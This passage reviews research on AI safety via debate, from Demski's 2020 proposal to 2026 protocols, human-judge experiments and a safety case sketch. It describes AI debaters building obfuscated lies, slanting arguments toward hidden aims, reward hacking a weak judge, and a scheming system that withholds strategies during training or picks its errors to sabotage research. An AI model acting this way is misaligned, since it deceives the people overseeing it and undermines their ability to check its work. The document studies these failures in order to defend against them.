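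Demski was right to lower his confidence, because on his own assumptions a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find the misleading replies. The protection is therefore likely to be weakest for the most capable systems, which people most need help supervising. His argument also starts with debaters that are already mostly honest, and he had no procedure for making them so.

It also removes most of the case for the +1/−2 rule. Demski had wanted the rule to stop a losing debater from lying indefinitely. If convincing lies are always available, perfect players can settle into dishonesty under any scoring rule, but if such lies are hard to find during training, the losing debater should run out of them anyway. He concluded that the situation "would have to be pretty weird" for the rule to be useful. Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could support the claim that debate leads to honest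 behaviour in practice.

### What the judge may take on trust

Another commenter doubted that the judge could avoid assuming that one debater is honest. If the judge can't trust unchallenged claims, the commenter reasoned, a fair share of them must be false, and a few false claims are enough to ruin a large argument. For example, if 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, a 1,000-claim argument will be entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Getting one good answer would take an enormous number of debates. The commenter asked whether Demski wanted to use debate only to discover that AI systems give bad answers.

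Demski replied that he hoped for good answers too, but only to NP-like questions, whose explanations are short. He wanted judges to be able to give their honest opinion throughout training and not to "pretend answers are honest at times when they're statistically not", but he wasn't asking them to distrust the debaters. The commenter clarified that assuming one debater is honest doesn't mean believing everything. When the debaters give different answers, the judge still doesn't know which to trust, but the judge can trust an answer that the other debater leaves unchallenged.

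Demski distinguished two kinds of honesty to explain why he found even that too much to ask. A statement is *a-honest* if no immediate honest counterargument would make the judge stop believing it. It is *b-honest* if it would survive an honest debate of many steps.

The difference shows up in route planning, which Demski had already used as an example. Suppose a debater proposes a route through 20 cities and says it is 900 km long. If a distance is wrong, the opponent can point to it and the judge can look it up. A judge who believes the debaters are a-honest can therefore accept the route when nobody objects.

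Suppose the debater instead states exactly how many of the possible routes are shorter than 1,000 km. From a fixed starting city, there are about 120 quadrillion orders in which to visit the other 19. If the count is wrong, there may be no single fact that proves it. The opponent has to ask for separate counts for each possible second city, dispute one of them, ask for counts for each possible third city, and so on, through as many as 18 rounds. Accepting an unchallenged count requires b-honesty, because the judge has to believe that the debaters would have carried this process through correctly.

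Demski thought training could build up a-honesty gradually. Early on, many opening statements have simple, honest refutations, so debaters learn to open honestly and then, for the same reason, to make honest first replies. He saw no such starting point for b-honesty. Honesty at one level depends on honest play at all the later levels, and until debaters have learned to track down errors, they do better by making the inconsistency harder to find. Judges then have little reason to trust unchallenged claims, and debaters learn very little from their verdicts. He saw this as the reason other proposals have to tell the judge to assume an honest debater. This plausibly explains the assumption, but Demski admitted that he had no training procedure that produced a-honesty either.

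The commenter also thought that Demski's plan to let judges consult earlier debaters reintroduced the same trust in a different form. Demski agreed that this would cause similar problems if trainers allowed it too soon, but said the earlier debaters only needed to be a-honest before judges could start consulting them.

Another partial agreement followed a comment presumably written by someone who worked on the debate rules, since it calls them "our most recent debate rules". Demski worried that those rules would still reward arguments that never reach anything checkable. The commenter replied that such arguments lose whenever some answer has an argument short enough to finish within the debate. Cross-examination could remove that limit, because each debater would commit to a whole argument in advance and the opponent would point to its weakest part. But this requires debaters with unlimited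 computing power. The commenter wrote that without it, debate probably can't supervise anything outside NP, because of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the flaw. Demski had reached nearly the same limit through his concerns about the judge.

### Short lies and long refutations

One commenter suggested looking for evidence in human debates on questions simple enough that the observer already knows the answer. The example was the claim that nobody can explain where the universe came from without God. The commenter considered this claim false but thought a full rebuttal needs a technical account of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. In a street debate, people instead trade short lines about who created God and whether the universe could always have existed, and neither side makes progress.

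The commenter suspected that there are more lies than truths, which gives the liar more freedom to pick something persuasive. More intelligent debaters might not help if the listener still can't follow the explanation.

Street debates are a poor model of a trained system with a judge who is trying to be fair. But Barnes and colleagues also had trouble with free-form debates, even with careful judges. Their rules are meant to narrow the dispute until a short answer is enough. The rules work only if someone can break the rebuttal into short pieces, which is close to assuming factored cognition again. If nobody can, the judge has to take in the whole explanation.

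Another commenter imagined a debate in which each speaker needs twice as long as the previous one, starting at 10 minutes. After ten turns, the judge would have listened for about 170 hours. Even if every bad argument had a defeater, as Demski assumed, the judge could run out of time before hearing the defeater that mattered.

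## Finding flaws and correcting fallible judges: research from 2020 to 2026

Even if every bad argument has a defeater, a debater still has to find it and the judge has to accept it. Training also has to produce debaters who look for defeaters instead of tricks. Since 2020, researchers have worked on all of these problems for debate in general, but not for Demski's game.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

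In December 2020, the month of Demski's post, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often build obfuscated arguments, meaning arguments with a fatal flaw that neither side can find. They had no fix.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater says the number has smaller factors, cites a standard test that shows this, and proves that the test works. A dishonest debater says it has none, picks some number X, and claims that no factor lies below X and none lies above it.

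At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about a thousand times. So the honest debater can only say there is a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the test.

RSA-2048 satisfies Demski's premise, because anyone who had a factor could show it to the judge, who could check it with a single division. The flaw would be easy to explain, but nobody can find it. Demski's premise rules out a different failure, in which someone has found the flaw but can't explain it to a human.

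Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might learn that errors in the proof are much easier to find than factors. Their debates between people about physics worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. A debater with a wrong answer picks a subclaim that would support it and has about an even chance of being true, then defends that subclaim the same way. The debater never needs to know which subclaims are false, and the opponent has no quick way to find out.

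Honest arguments looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped some of them out as trees, and less than half of a tree already contained around 30 claims. At the bottom of the tree, the debaters' probabilities for a claim differed by at most 100% against 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose it when it is wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one fatal error, ten random checks will find the error 1% of the time. But if the conclusion fails only when at least 250 steps are wrong, ten checks of an argument with a wrong conclusion will find an error about 94% of the time. Later protocols rely on this difference.

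### Making the other debater locate the error

In the older rules, the debater attacking an argument has to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) moved this burden to the debater making the argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges only the last subclaim. Alice earns points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more when the error is large.

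Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

The protocol also has to let an honest Alice win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that she can beat any Bob under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subquestion in her own breakdown of the problem, and the breakdown must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't create a large doubt about the conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

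If a conclusion depends on the findings of most studies, and two thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 1,000 claims to be true, ρ is 1,000. Most mathematical proofs are like this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and debate the rest.

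Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average score low without using much more computation than she does. This part of the proof doesn't depend on stability. If the only available argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which loses a useful answer but doesn't reward a false one.

Together, these results guarantee that if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob plays his best response to Alice's strategy, and Alice chooses her strategy expecting him to do so, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the judge can still get individual debates wrong.

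The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims Alice uses at each level. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. In an earlier preprint, the definition of stability made the theorem's main proof fail. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the error and fixed it.

This protocol still depends on factored cognition, because Alice has to break the question into parts. Bob also never explains what is wrong with her argument, so the protocol doesn't use defeaters.

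### When honesty is the best strategy against anyone

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, using fractional block sensitivity, a measure from complexity theory that is equivalent to the ρ in prover-estimator debate. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. If not, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds from the same calculation, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

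Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support her claim. If she counts 50 supporting papers, a single mistake would overturn her majority. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument. If she counts 66 and the majority claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and find an error about a quarter of the time, without knowing where the errors are.

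The chance of catching Alice shrinks with each level. When ρ is 4 and there are three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 repetitions raise that to 95%. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at every level, checking the whole tree would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

Li and colleagues proved that honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other debater does. If Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable breakdown of it, she wins by being honest, however Bob plays. If her claim is false, Bob can follow the same procedure against any Alice and will almost certainly catch her with enough repetitions. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does. The new guarantee also holds for each question separately, not just on average. It is much stronger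 than Demski's, since his honest player could do badly against a dishonest one.

Li and colleagues also proved a limit on such protocols. They treated human judgement as a black box, so Bob and the judge can ask for a human verdict on a claim but can't use knowledge of how people reach their verdicts. Even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's whole tree, he and the judge together need roughly ρ<sup>d</sup> verdicts for a tree with d levels. When ρ is 4 and the tree has three levels, they need at least 58 verdicts to be right 95% of the time. If each claim instead needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, they need about 870,000.

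So better rules alone won't be enough for long arguments in which every step matters. A protocol would have to use information about human judgement beyond its verdicts, or some other structure in the problem. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could inspect how a person reaches a judgement the way one can read a program's code.

Splitting questions may also leave out much of what an AI system knows. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts that people haven't. Barnes and Christiano had noticed something similar with human experts, who often know an answer from experience but can't give a layperson a short chain of reasons for it.

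### Judges who start out wrong

In the two protocols above, the human verdict on the last claim is correct by definition. Demski wanted debate to work for judges who make mistakes, which the opponent's replies would correct. Two experiments from October 2026 tested fallible human judges in ordinary debates, where no one had to split the question into parts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human judges about ten scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, with three turns each, and the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy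 did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This is some evidence that hearing the other side corrects people, but I wouldn't give much weight to the size of the gain, because there were only two possible answers and a debate that left everyone guessing at random would have raised accuracy to 50%. After the real debates, more than 40% of judges were still wrong. The debaters also had not been trained to exploit these judges.

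When judging from their own beliefs, most of the language models tested were more accurate than people before the debate, but debate improved their accuracy less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who use models to judge debates during training therefore can't assume that results from human judges will apply.

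Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied deliberate manipulation. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were unmanipulated. In the other 64, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias, such as repeating early information to anchor the judge, adding unnecessary length, using fallacies or using jargon. The manipulating side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

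Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, manipulation moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the average effect of unscreened manipulation could be smaller.

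The opponent's replies didn't correct these errors, but Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's turns and left the opponent's text as it was in the original debate, so the opponent never said that a long passage added nothing or that an inference was a fallacy. The study shows that judges are vulnerable to manipulation that nobody points out, but it doesn't test Demski's claim that an opponent could point it out successfully.

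There is weak evidence that pointing out the manipulation might help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they were asked which side was manipulating after they gave their verdict, and some may have suspected the side they had already rejected.

Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke last (41%). Demski had worried about the advantage of speaking last, but these figures are weak evidence about the effect of speaking order. The order was fixed within each story, so two of the four stories may have been easier.

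### Right verdicts and slanted arguments

Debaters can also influence a judge's beliefs about other questions, even when the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. To win, a debater can choose evidence that shows the bridge is unsafe and also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debate isn't about the cause, so the verdict doesn't show whether the debater was trying to influence the judge's view of it.

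Their model gives a debater a hidden aim in addition to winning the debate. They applied it to a protocol that goes through a long computation one step at a time, so this result also depends on breaking the question into parts. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and Bob can stop the debate if her number is too far off. Both estimate these probabilities from samples, so Bob has to allow for small differences. Alice can use this allowance to shift every report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact.

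Holland and colleagues proved that if Δ is small enough, this barely changes her chance of winning. But the information the debate gives away about the hidden fact still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a constant fraction of all there is to reveal.

This proves that a debater can win honestly while pursuing a hidden aim, but it gives little indication of how serious the problem is in practice. Under the paper's settings, Alice's chance of winning is guaranteed only for shifts below 1 in 2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. However, a debater writing ordinary prose has far more freedom than one reporting probabilities.

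As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average drift over many recent steps. An unbiased Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice with a large enough persistent bias wins less than 1% of the time. Smaller biases still get through, and the verifier has more to check. Demski's rules would have trouble with this kind of bias because his judge scores one contribution at a time, and the bias is visible only across many.

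### What training has found so far

In the comments on his post, Demski fell back on the hope that misleading replies would be hard to find during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. One co-author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Demski about scoring.

They trained a Gemini model to play both sides, Alice and Bob, in a debate about mathematics problems. Alice gave a solution, Bob criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Bob got whatever reward Alice didn't. This training didn't use the correct answers, but the researchers knew them, so they could measure how often the judge was fooled.

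Without Bob, Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and her accuracy fell as her reward rose. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when Bob took part. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on correct answers. Bob made only a small difference to the peak, but with him her accuracy also held up as training went on, which matters more because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

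However, the first version of the game failed. With no limit on length, Bob's criticisms became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Many of these criticisms were pseudo-defeaters, which persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also stops Bob from fully explaining complicated errors. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers add restrictions like this.

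This counts against Demski's hope, at least for weak judges. Training didn't have to produce skilled lying in one step, because writing a little more already helped. A careful person may be harder to fool with extra length, although length also had the largest estimated effect in Liu and colleagues' study.

Critics can also miss real defeaters or fail to persuade the judge of them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the debaters, and judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. In 14 of 20 settings, these made up at least 70% of all errors, so missed or unpersuasive defeaters were a bigger problem there than convincing fake ones.

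### What a safety case would need from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that before relying on a system trained this way, a developer needs evidence that training has come close to the best play for both debaters, and that the best play is honest. A capable system could keep training from getting that close by never trying certain strategies, so that training never rewards them. For example, a debater might hold back a good objection to keep people from learning about it. In Demski's game, it could do this by conceding.

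The sketch therefore requires exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up strategies that would earn it much more reward. One idea is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her score hardly drops, she probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. Nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee, and the sketch treats this as a major gap.

The sketch allows the system a small rate of dishonest answers in settings where serious harm would take many bad actions, such as an AI research agent in an offline datacentre that the developer regularly resets. An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run and gets 0.1% of them wrong makes about one error per run, which may be acceptable if sabotaging the research would take twenty. The sketch assumes that every error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming system could choose its errors carefully.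 Training also has to continue while the system is in use, so that its error rate doesn't rise. The approach doesn't work where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

Random mistakes by human judges are also tolerable, because they should average out over training. Systematic mistakes don't average out, so a judge with a consistent bias toward long answers is more dangerous than one who is often confused. The sketch still depends on breaking questions into parts. It assumes that people would usually reach the truth if they could follow every branch of the argument to the end, and it acknowledges that research taste may be hard to defend this way.
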